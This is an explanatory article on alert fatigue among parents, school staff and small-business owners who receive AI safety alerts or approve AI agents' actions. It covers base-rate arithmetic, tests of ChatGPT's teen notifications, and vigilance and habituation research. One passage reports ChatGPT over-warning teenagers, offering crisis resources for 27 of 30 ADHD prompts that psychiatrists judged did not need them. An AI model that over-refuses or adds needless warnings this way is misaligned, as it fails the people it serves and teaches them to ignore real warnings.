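# Alert fatigue when parents, teachers and small business owners supervise AI systems

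## Who receives AI escalations at home, in schools and in small firms

Alert fatigue occurs when a person pays less attention to warnings, and responds to them less, after receiving many that were mostly needless. Hospital staff and computer-security teams have long dealt with it. It now also concerns parents, teachers and small business owners, because AI systems have begun to send them warnings and ask them to make decisions. An *escalation* is any message in which an AI system refers a matter to a person. A *lay overseer* is someone who receives escalations without training in the subject or in supervision, and who has other duties.

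A parent can receive AI escalations by linking a ChatGPT account to a teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent may get a safety notification when trained reviewers see a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or when the company deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The alert comes by email, text or push notification and briefly describes the type of concern, sometimes with a pointer to sources of help. It includes nothing the teenager wrote, and OpenAI's support staff cannot provide the transcript. Each teenager can link to only one parent, so one person has to decide how to respond to the alert. Meta announced similar alerts for teenagers' AI chats in July, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck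 and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that Google appears to be building them for its Gemini chatbot.

In Vancouver, Washington, a principal called in Bryn Foster, a high-school sophomore, after she wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how such writing reaches school staff. Software from the company Gaggle scans what students write on school accounts and devices, day and night. When the algorithm detects a possible sign of bullying, self-harm, suicide or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the matter may be serious. The school's emergency contacts often get these alerts on their phones late at night.

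In a small firm, the escalation may be a request to approve a payment. Qonto, which provides business accounts, has AI agents that prepare pay slips, invoices and bank transfers. Anthropic, which supplies Qonto with AI models, reports that customers delegate transfers as large as €100,000 to these agents and give the final approval themselves. Few of those customers have a finance team. Anthropic also sells a package, *Claude for Small Business*, in which the AI does the work and the owner approves it "before anything sends, posts, or pays". An agent with access to a firm's files might also ask for approval to delete a folder of old records.

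### Alerts and approval requests

The parent and the principal received *alerts*, which warn of a possible problem and leave the person to act. The business owner received an *approval request*, which holds an action until the person answers yes or no. The difference matters most when the recipient is not paying attention. If a parent ignores an alert, nothing happens, and the teenager is left to deal with any problem alone. If an owner ignores an approval request, the payment stays unsent, and since the owner wanted it sent, the easiest response is to press yes. Tired people will probably ignore alerts and approve requests without checking them.

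An alert may contain very little, so a careful response begins with finding out what happened. OpenAI tells parents to check in with the teenager, ask about immediate safety, listen without judgment and help them reach someone they trust, a professional or a crisis helpline. If the danger looks immediate, the parent should call the emergency services. This takes far longer than reading a notification. EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* reports that Brittani Phillips, a middle-school counselor in Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader at around 7 p.m. and spent her evening on the phone with the student's mother. Schools have to involve more people. According to District Administration's summary of its advice, the research institute RAND wants technical staff, safety staff, counselors and school leaders to coordinate their response,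 have a crisis plan already in place and record what followed each alert.

People who receive an alert can act on it quickly without assessing it carefully. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose offensive joke in a school chat set off Gaggle's software. Officers arrested her the same morning. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Her mother said the context showed the joke was not a threat, and Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended.

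An approval request requires someone to check an action before the AI takes it. Anthropic's *Using Claude for your small business* gives a payroll example. Claude builds a 30-day cash forecast from the bank balance, open invoices, bills and incoming settlements, and the owner reviews it before deciding whether to chase overdue customers. Claude then ranks those customers and drafts a reminder to each, friendly or firm depending on the customer's payment history. The owner reads every draft, edits it if needed, and approves it. To do this well, the owner has to notice a bill missing from the forecast, or remember that a "repeat late payer" was disputing a faulty delivery, even though Claude's output may not include either fact.

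In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) drew a more general list of needs from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They found that to oversee an agent effectively, people need to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervene before a small divergence becomes a serious failure. A shop owner has the same four needs but probably starts with less knowledge of the system than the laboratory staff did.

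### Counting right and wrong escalations

A case is anything the system could escalate, such as a message, a document or a payment. Each case is either harmful or harmless, and the system either escalates it or does not.

| | Harmful case | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|
| **System escalates** | A: true alarm | B: false alarm |
| **System does not escalate** | C: miss | D: rightly left alone |

Four measures follow from the counts in the boxes:

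- *Base rate* = (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all cases that are truly harmful.
- *Sensitivity* = A / (A + C), the share of harmful cases that the system escalates.
- *False-alarm rate* = B / (B + D), the share of harmless cases that the system escalates.
- *Precision* = A / (A + B), the share of escalations that concern a truly harmful case. Medicine calls this positive predictive value.

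Precision depends heavily on the base rate. With base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 documents are dangerous, and that the software escalates 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the rest. Staff receive nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so precision is about 8 percent, even though the software classified 99 percent of the harmless documents correctly.

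People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. Lurye found that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of their Gaggle alerts to be nonissues, which puts precision at a little over a third. Calculating the false-alarm rate would also require the number of harmless documents the software scanned. Sensitivity is even harder to establish because it requires a count of the dangerous documents the software did not flag. False alarms may also have some use. One Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that alerts gave her a reason to meet students she did not yet know.

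The *threshold* is the risk score above which the system escalates. Lowering it raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. In *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its parental controls announcement, OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and preferred that to staying silent. Approval requests often depend on a rule, such as "ask before every payment", instead of a score. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are then both 100 percent, and precision equals the base rate. If one payment in 500 is wrong, the owner answers 499 needless requests for each one that matters. Anthropic's *Claude for small business* lets users choose how often Claude asks.

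Separate measures describe how a person handles escalations. *Capacity* is the number of escalations a person can examine properly in a given period. Qonto's agents generated more than 500 monthly invoices for one customer in a single batch, and checking them all at a minute each would take over eight hours. The *catch rate* is the share of escalated harmful cases that the person stops. A harmful case that the person lets through is also a miss, so the share of all harmful cases stopped is sensitivity multiplied by the catch rate. If a system has 90 percent sensitivity and the owner catches half of the harmful cases it escalates, together they stop 45 percent of all harmful cases. There may be too few real harmful cases to measure a catch rate, so someone can insert a *planted test*, a harmless escalation that looks dangerous, to see whether the person notices.

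Several other terms describe how attention fails. *Rubber-stamping* is approving or dismissing escalations without examining them. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence, as when someone stops noticing a phone's buzz. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection as someone watches continuously for rare events. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it can affect someone who is rested and has seen only one escalation all week.

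### How lay overseers differ from trained ones

Nurses, security analysts and content moderators also respond to machine-generated warnings as part of their jobs. The table shows typical conditions, but individual hospitals, companies and families vary a good deal.

| | Training | Protected time | Colleagues to consult | Means of checking | Feedback on past decisions | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
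| **Parent** | None | None | A partner or friend, perhaps | Talking to the teenager | Whatever the teenager discloses | Own child |
| **School employee** | In education; seldom in handling alerts | Little; alerts also come at night | Counselors and principal, in school hours | The flagged text; talking to the student | Some, through later contact | Duty to the student; the school's liability |
| **Small-firm owner** | In own trade | None | An accountant, perhaps | Bank records, invoices, the agent's summary | Late, through complaints or the month-end books | Own money; wants the task done |
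| **Nurse** | Clinical | Part of the shift, shared among patients | Ward staff and doctors | Examining the patient | Often within minutes | Professional duty |
| **Security analyst** | Technical | Yes, reviewing alerts is the job | Shift team, senior analysts | Logs and other tools | Incident reviews; some intrusions stay hidden | Professional duty |
| **Content moderator** | In written policies | Yes, often under quotas | Team leads, specialists | The post and the policy | Audits and appeals | Job performance; exposure to distressing material |

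Not all school employees are laypeople. A counselor knows a good deal about suicide risk, but the alert may go to a teacher. Teachers generally have to respond to monitoring alerts, and few have learned how to do so privately and securely, according to *Hidden Harms* (2022), a set of survey findings from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. Education Week (2022) reported that 65 percent of teachers said they were responsible for following up alerts, while 31 percent had received guidance on using the systems securely. Teachers would need more than such guidance to judge whether a student is in danger. Training on suicide risk improved teachers' knowledge in every study of the subject in the review *Secondary School Teachers’ Disorder-Specific Mental Health Literacy*, though the reviewers thought teachers still needed more confidence about what to do once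 they had identified a student at risk.

Counselors are short of time. Edutopia reported an American average of 376 students per counselor in 2023–24, against a recommended 250. On weekends and holidays, nobody may be at work to read an alert, and researchers writing in Time found that many schools automatically send suicide-risk alerts to local police at those times.

How an adult can check an alert depends on what information the system sends. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a student chatbot that first asks the student whether it has understood the risk correctly. If the student confirms a severe issue, school staff receive an email and a text with the worrying message and the answers from the risk screening. A parent who receives a ChatGPT notification is told only the type of concern.

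A personal stake probably makes parents more careful, but it gives small business owners reasons both to check an agent's work and to let it through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent is also its overseer, pursuing a goal while judging whether each step towards it is safe. An owner who stops to check a payroll run delays the work the agent was meant to speed up, whereas a nurse does not lose an evening's work by stopping to look at an alarm.

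### Too many escalations, or almost none

Some lay overseers receive a great many escalations, and users of AI agents are the clearest example. Mitchell and colleagues describe people who approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent moving and stop looking closely at what they approve, a condition known as "approval fatigue". Staff in a monitored school district can end up in the same position, since the software covers every student at all hours. Each person's load depends on how the district divides the alerts, and one Vancouver counselor received only three or four a month.

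Most parents receive too few alerts to become fatigued. An alert may come once in a child's adolescence, or never. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports on a test by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, though OpenAI disputes the findings. Vigilance decrement does not apply either, because parents are not continuously watching for alerts. Their problem is lack of practice. A parent who has never seen such a message may take it for a scam, panic, or confront the teenager in anger. In its coverage of Meta's alerts, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) asked parents how prepared they were for the conversation that follows. Parents may also take a long period without alerts as proof that all is well, but OpenAI warns that its notifications may not identify every concern.

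Reducing the number of escalations should help an owner who faces fifty approval requests a day, but it doesn't help a parent who has received one in three years and needs to know what the message means and whom to call.

Hardly anyone has measured how carefully lay overseers examine the escalations they receive. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked teachers about their duties and training, and surveys in Durham, North Carolina, found that most school staff thought Gaggle helpful, but neither measured how often teachers opened an alert and thought about it. Most of the measured evidence on fatigue comes from software users, hospital staff, security analysts and content moderators. Software users are the most similar to lay overseers because most of them also have no training, though they usually have less to lose from a browser warning than a parent has from a missed alert. The trained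 groups mostly work under better conditions. If nurses stop responding to alarms with the patient in front of them, a shop owner facing the same volume alone late at night is unlikely to do better. The specific numbers apply less well to lay overseers than the general pattern does, because a nurse may hear more alarms in one shift than a parent receives in years. No one has established how many escalations a lay person can handle before their attention declines.

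## Counting the alerts and the false ones

Anyone who sets up an escalation channel should first estimate how many escalations each person will get and how many of them will be real. If a system scans *N* cases a month, with base rate *p*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, it sends

*N*(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

escalations, of which *Nsp* concern a truly harmful case. Dividing the total by the number of people who share the work gives one person's load. Schools, parents and shop owners seldom know these rates in advance, so they have to rely on what other people received or on a trial of their own.

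### What staff in Lawrence received

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, switched on Gaggle across its schools on 20 November 2023. In roughly the first four weeks, the software made 408 detections and sent staff 188 alerts, about seven a day, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. At the school board's December meeting, Superintendent Anthony Lewis apologised to administrators and mental-health staff, particularly for alerts that reached them outside working hours.

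Nine of those 188 alerts were urgent, or about one every three days. Staff got about twenty non-urgent alerts for each urgent one. Gaggle sorts its detections into three levels. It records minor offences, such as swearing, without alerting anyone. "Questionable Content" produces a non-urgent alert for a school's administrators to review. "Potential Student Situations", which include warning signs of suicide or violence, prompt an immediate phone call, a text and an email.

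Seven alerts a day is not many for a whole district. The district's older filter produced about 20,000 keyword detections a day over the same weeks, and reading one day's worth at ten seconds each would have taken 55 hours. But G.R. Gordon-Ross, a software developer on the school board who had supported the purchase of Gaggle, said many staff had expected the software to alert them only rarely. Some schools received a great many alerts in the first week. The mental-health teams had not been trained on the system, so some people began getting notifications without knowing what they were. Counting only the alerts would also underestimate the work, because state law requires a parent's consent before a school evaluates a student's mental health, and the teams could do little about a warning of suicidal thoughts until they had reached the family.

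Lurye's finding that almost two-thirds of the district's alerts were nonissues comes from a longer count, which the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. The count covers more than 1,200 alerts over ten months. That is about four a day, including weekends, of which between two and three were false. Student homework caused over 200 of the false alarms, or about one in six of all alerts. Gaggle also flagged photographs from a photography class as nudity, and the school called the students to the principal's office before finding out that the software was wrong. The daily average was lower than in the launch weeks, perhaps because officials adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, or because the ten months included school holidays.

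Each person's share depends on how the district distributes the alerts. If twenty schools divided four alerts a day evenly, each principal would get one every five days, and one that mattered about every two weeks. Adding names to a school's contact list would not reduce this load unless those people took turns, because everyone on the list receives every alert for that school. Lawrence later moved some of this work away from the schools. Gaggle's contract ended in summer 2025, and a district-level team managed the alerts while the replacement was rolled out, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*.

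Precision also depends on which alerts people count as real. Officials thought a little over a third of the alerts in the ten-month count deserved some attention, whereas Gaggle classed only 5 percent of the launch alerts as urgent. A principal can estimate the amount of reading from the total number of alerts, and the number of night-time calls about possible suicides from the urgent ones. Neither figure is an independent check, because officials may have wrongly dismissed some alerts, for example when a student in trouble denied it, and Gaggle itself decides which alerts are urgent.

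In MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, district officials answering a records request wrote that they had no audit of Gaggle's efficacy or bias, only a summary of how many alerts they had received in each category. That summary leaves out messages that Gaggle should have flagged but didn't. *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that student journalists at Lawrence High School wrote test messages about self-harm that Gaggle failed to detect. Their tests show that Gaggle misses some messages, but a few tests cannot give a reliable rate.

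A school can't reliably predict how many alerts it will get from another district's total. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, Lurye reported, or about one every three days. Lawrence, a much smaller district, received about ten times as many alerts per day. The Polk officers may have seen only the most serious cases, since their alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts. A school can get a better estimate by running the software for a few weeks with notifications off and counting the alerts it would have sent.

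### How an alert reaches a parent

According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), automated systems flag possible cases of self-harm, and the company's trained reviewers then check them. OpenAI contacts the parent only if the reviewers see signs of acute distress, so the parent never learns of the cases the reviewers dismiss.

OpenAI added the alerts about account bans for violence in July 2026, according to an update in its *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), the German edition of the same announcement. The company intends these alerts to be narrow, excluding fiction, gaming, political discussion, general anger and abstract questions, so a story like the one that got Bryn Foster called in to see the principal should not trigger one. In August, OpenAI also announced alerts about eating disorders in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Each new category adds its own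 false alarms. If three detectors each wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless accounts, with little overlap, together they would flag almost 3 percent.

Instagram alerts a supervising parent when a teenager repeatedly tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta says in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that it analysed search behaviour, consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm, and chose a threshold of "a few searches within a short period of time". It wanted to avoid unnecessary notifications because too many would make all of them less useful, but it accepted that it would still alert some parents without real cause.

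Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5 percent of untroubled teenagers make such a search in a month, out of curiosity or for a school project, and that 0.5 percent make several close together. Alerting parents after the first search would produce ten times as many false alarms as waiting for several. But a teenager in real distress may search once, find the results blocked and not try again, and if alerts wait for repeated searches, the parent would never hear of it.

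### Why most alerts can be false when few families get one

Acute distress is rare in any given month, and this rarity affects the alerts more than the software's quality does. In an invented group of 10,000 teenagers with linked accounts, 20 are in acute distress during a month. The software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

- It flags 18 of the 20 teenagers in distress.
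- It also flags 1 percent of the other 9,980, which is about 100.
- Precision is 18 / 118, or about 15 percent.

If all these alerts went straight to parents, 85 percent would be false. But with 118 alerts a month among 10,000 families, each family would get only about one every seven years on average.

With reviewers who pass on 90 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the false ones, parents receive 16 real alerts and 10 false ones, so precision rises to 62 percent. But the system then finds only 81 percent of the teenagers in distress, because the software misses 10 percent of them and the reviewers dismiss 10 percent of the rest. The table also shows results for the software alone when distress is rarer or more common.

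| | Real alerts a month | False alerts a month | Precision | Share of distressed teenagers found | One alert per family every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software alone, 20 in distress** | 18 | 100 | 15% | 90% | 7 years |
| **Software and reviewers, 20 in distress** | 16 | 10 | 62% | 81% | 32 years |
| **Software alone, 5 in distress** | 4.5 | 100 | 4% | 90% | 8 years |
| **Software alone, 100 in distress** | 90 | 99 | 48% | 90% | 4 years |

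The number of false alerts hardly changes with the base rate, because nearly all the teenagers in every row are harmless cases. With the same software, about half the alerts would therefore be correct in a group with a lot of distress, and one in 25 in a group with very little. A company cannot promise a precision figure without knowing who will use the product.

If errors fell at random, a family without reviewers would have about a 45 percent chance of receiving at least one false alarm between a child's thirteenth and eighteenth birthdays. Reviewers would reduce that chance to about 6 percent. Real errors would probably affect the same teenagers repeatedly, such as those who write dark fiction or song lyrics, so fewer families would get false alarms and some of those families would get several.

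In this example, the reviewers remove about 90 false alarms a month and miss about two real cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a false alarm harms a family, where the company sets its threshold, and whether reviewers can dismiss nine in ten false cases. The software has already misclassified every false case they see, and a convincing short story might fool the reviewers too.

The reviewers, instead of the parents, would have to examine nearly 12,000 cases a month for every million linked teenagers, or about 390 a day, most of them harmless. The parents' alerts would then depend on the reviewers continuing to read carefully.

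### Testing for missed alerts

The example assumes that the software detects 90 percent of teenagers in distress. The best public test of that assumption for ChatGPT gave a much less favourable result, though it did not measure sensitivity directly. The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, published the test as *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October 2026. The Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it receives some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, and says that it keeps full editorial control.

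In the larger part of the test, staff posed as a 13-year-old with a linked parent account and sent ChatGPT 450 prompts over several weeks. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of these warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline number or a referral to a professional. The parent account received two notifications, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Each arrived within an hour of the testing on that topic. Neither gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no further notifications as the conversations on those topics continued.

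An earlier run, before ChatGPT for Teens launched, used 990 prompts on another account, and 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. It also produced two notifications, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.

ChatGPT alerted the parent on this account at least once to each of the two dangers that OpenAI lists as reasons for notifying a parent. Dividing two by 251 gives under 1 percent, but that is not the share of dangerous cases ChatGPT catches. All 450 prompts came from one account, so from a parent's point of view they concerned one child, and 251 separate alerts about that child would have been useless. Many of the prompts also dealt with conditions such as psychosis and mania, which are not on OpenAI's list. And a message can justify giving a teenager a hotline number without justifying a call to the parent.

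A smaller experiment casts doubt on the alerts' sensitivity. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history, linked each one to a parent, and posed as four teenagers who expressed explicit suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none produced a notification. The Institute concluded that the alerts depend more on weeks of history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, a teenager who first discloses a crisis after months of using ChatGPT for homework may get no more protection than a new user.

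OpenAI replied that the testing did not "accurately reflect" how its safeguards work. In a Reuters story published by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a spokesperson said that most of the tests might have begun and ended before the parental controls became active. The company told the Institute that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive notifications. It told Tech Times UK that this delay applies only once, while it checks the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending each later notification in under an hour.

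The reply may explain why some of the accounts produced no alert. The Institute checked its records, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its findings. If only three accounts were fully active and ChatGPT detected 90 percent of such cases, the chance of no alert from any of the three would be one in a thousand. This calculation treats the three conversations as independent, although the testers reused the same four characters. Even so, the correction would have to be very large to make a 90 percent detection rate plausible for new accounts.

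The Institute's explanation is less certain than its count. The accounts that produced notifications had long histories, but they were also paid, while the new accounts were free. The testers also sent different prompts to the two groups. Account history is a reasonable guess at the cause, and OpenAI could confirm or rule it out by publishing what triggers a notification.

ChatGPT also over-warned the teenagers themselves. The psychiatrists judged that none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. The Institute worried that a teenager who gets many needless referrals will stop reading them before one matters.

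When sensitivity is low, a parent can conclude less from receiving no alert. In the invented group, one teenager in 500 is in acute distress. If software and reviewers together find 81 percent of the teenagers in distress, the risk for a teenager whose parent has received no alert falls to about one in 2,600. If they find only 20 percent, it falls to about one in 620, which is only slightly lower than the original one in 500. A parent without a linked account never receives alerts, and so can conclude nothing from their absence.

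OpenAI has not published the figures that would replace these guesses. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked accounts, how long notifications took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October. Geo News reported its finding that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but gave no count of notifications. At that rate, each of the Institute's hour-long conversations equals at least four days of average use.

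Even a bare count of notifications would help, because parents could divide it by the number of linked accounts to see how often to expect one. That rate would also set an upper limit on the system's sensitivity. If OpenAI sent one notification a month for every 10,000 linked teenagers, and 20 of them were in acute distress, the system could find at most 5 percent of those 20. Measuring precision would require asking parents what they learned when they talked to their child.

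### Approval requests and suspect orders in small firms

Published counts are scarcer still for small firms, but owners can count their own alerts more easily than parents can. An AI agent that asks before every payment or message leaves a list of its requests, so a week of use is enough to measure the volume of alerts. The base rate of errors takes longer to establish. The owner can check the last few hundred payments and count those that went to the wrong account, were for the wrong amount or were made twice. Even if 300 payments in a row were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

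If an agent asks for 30 approvals a day and one in 500 requests is wrong, the owner will receive a wrong one about every 17 working days. Checking them all takes half an hour a day at one minute each. This owner receives more escalations in a week than a parent in the earlier example would in a lifetime, and a much smaller share of them are real.

An online shop might receive 100 orders a day, one of them fraudulent, and use software that flags 80 percent of fraudulent orders and 5 percent of honest ones. The owner would then receive about six flagged orders a day, about five of them honest. Precision is about 14 percent, close to the figure for the parents' alerts without reviewers, but the shop's flags come daily. If each takes ten minutes to check against the address, the payment details and the customer's earlier orders, the owner spends about an hour a day on them.

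An owner without that hour has to ship all the flagged orders or cancel them all. Shipping them lets through the frauds the software caught, while cancelling them turns away five honest customers a day. The owner will learn about the frauds when the real cardholders dispute the charges, but may never learn that the other alerts were false, because most of the honest customers will probably just shop elsewhere.

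## Why people stop examining alerts

An owner who ships every flagged order without looking may have watched the screen for too long, stopped noticing the flag, learned that it is usually wrong, or run out of time. These causes lead to the same behaviour but need different remedies. A break helps someone who has been watching a screen for an hour, but not someone who has correctly learned that five flags in six are false. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes separately, in laboratory experiments on students. Like lay overseers, the students had no training in supervision, but they had little to lose beyond a small bonus.

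### Watching for too long

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the test named after him, people watch a pointer move in steps on a clock-like device and report an occasional double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the experimental study of the problem to his 1948 article and a later monograph, which showed that people detected fewer targets after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect.

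Much shorter interruptions can also help. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Over time, those who worked without a pause detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects.

Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watching for a target. In some experiments, watchers became worse at telling a target from a non-target. In others, they could tell the two apart as well as before but grew more reluctant to report a target when in doubt. In one experiment from the late 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger. As the session went on, they reported fewer targets but also made fewer false reports, and their ability to tell the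 two kinds of row apart did not change. Klein and Feltmate point out that people who look away or daydream would also make fewer correct and false reports, so the cause may not be clear from the scores alone.

The vigilance decrement could affect an owner who watches an agent work for an hour or goes through 500 invoices in one sitting, but it can't explain why someone dismisses the first alert of the day.

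### Whether attention runs out like fuel

One explanation for the decline is that watching uses up a limited supply of mental energy. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* lists this idea, called resource depletion, as one of the two main types of vigilance theory. If it were right and applied to all decisions, an owner's tenth approval of the day would get less thought than the first, however much time had passed between them. An escalation channel would then need a daily limit on the number of decisions it sends to the owner.

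The best-known version of this idea is *ego depletion*, a term the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998 for a temporary loss of self-control after a person exerts it. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual experiment. One group does a task that demands self-control, and another does an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that the first group will do worse.

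Published studies seemed to support the theory. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* gives their average effect as 0.62 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when researchers corrected for this, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. According to *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, an insider's account of the project, Baumeister's group had supported the protocol beforehand, and the laboratories found a trivial effect, indistinguishable from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failed replication, using data from Many Labs 3, a separate multi-laboratory project.

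Defenders of the theory fault the tasks used to test it. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the 23 laboratories used a weak version of the original task. In Baumeister's version, participants first got into the habit of crossing out every letter *e* and then had to resist it under more complicated rules, but the replication left out the step that formed the habit. Englert and Bertrams argue that a later multi-site test did not settle the matter either. These objections are fair, and some demanding task may deplete self-control, but they give no reason to think that reading an alert does.

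The failed replications weaken the analogy with fuel, but they don't cast doubt on the vigilance decrement itself, which many laboratories have observed. Mackworth's results also weaken the analogy. A half-hour break might restore fuel, but a telephone call gives the watcher something else to do, and feedback provides information without rest. An owner can be too sleepy at midnight to read an invoice properly, but there is little evidence that people start each day with a fixed number of good decisions.

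### Seeing the same message again

People can habituate to a message without watching for long. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to an unconscious comparison. The brain forms a model of a warning when the person first sees it and compares later warnings with that model. If a new warning matches, the brain suppresses its response, and the person pays less attention to the warning.

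In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy*, Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2014) used brain scans to observe part of this process. Activity in the visual processing areas fell sharply as people saw the same warnings repeatedly, and less sharply for images of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that habituation does not come from laziness or carelessness, which would explain why telling people to take warnings seriously achieves so little.

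A weaker response in the brain's visual areas doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision, so Vance and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings recovered at least partly overnight but still declined over the week. In the second, people installing phone apps over three weeks became less likely to heed warnings about the apps' access to their data. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments.

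Habituation can also keep people from noticing what a message says. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. A business owner who has approved thirty identical-looking payment requests could similarly miss a new account number.

Habituation is specific to what the person has seen. *Habituation as optimal filtering* notes that the response recovers when a different stimulus appears, whereas general tiredness should weaken the response to anything. But a new message has to look different enough to have this effect. *The Fog of Warnings* found, in two field experiments and one brain-scan experiment, that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings that resemble them, even when people can consciously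 tell them apart.

Parents could ignore even their first safety alert out of habit if it arrives as a push notification, because it will look like the hundreds that other apps have sent that week.

### Learning that most alarms are false

People also ignore alarms because they have learned from false ones not to trust them. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this *cry-wolf effect* in experiments he published in 1984. Participants faced the threat of an electric shock, with three successive warnings and three minutes to protect themselves. He measured their fear and protective behaviour, and found that most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began.

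Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how closely people's response rates follow the reliability of alarms. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The rest answered either all of the alarms or none.

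Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell a true alarm from a false one. If a share *p* of alarms is true and the person answers a share *q* at random, the share of correct decisions is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

When 25 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them makes the correct decision 62.5 percent of the time, while a person who ignores them all is correct 75 percent of the time. Answering alarms at the rate they are true, known as probability matching, also leaves three-quarters of the true alarms unanswered. It may feel like a compromise between taking alarms seriously and getting on with the work.

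Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more people at the extremes. In their experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while supervising quality control in a simulated chemical plant. When an alarm flagged a container as possibly faulty, the student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, and could not check it first. The detector caught 80 percent of faulty containers and also flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true.

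Of the 35 students who faced alarms that were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. A group average can therefore look like matching, or answering alarms about as often as they are true, even when many members of the group are not matching. The two experiments are not fully comparable, because when 10 or 90 percent of alarms are true, matching is almost the same as answering none or all of them. Manzey and colleagues also told their students exactly how reliable the alarms were, which parents and owners rarely know.

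In a second experiment, 80 other students could check whether an alarm was true. The check was always accurate, but it took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored nearly all of them. In a third experiment, with 60 students, the check took about 14 seconds and the results were similar. Only three students ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms.

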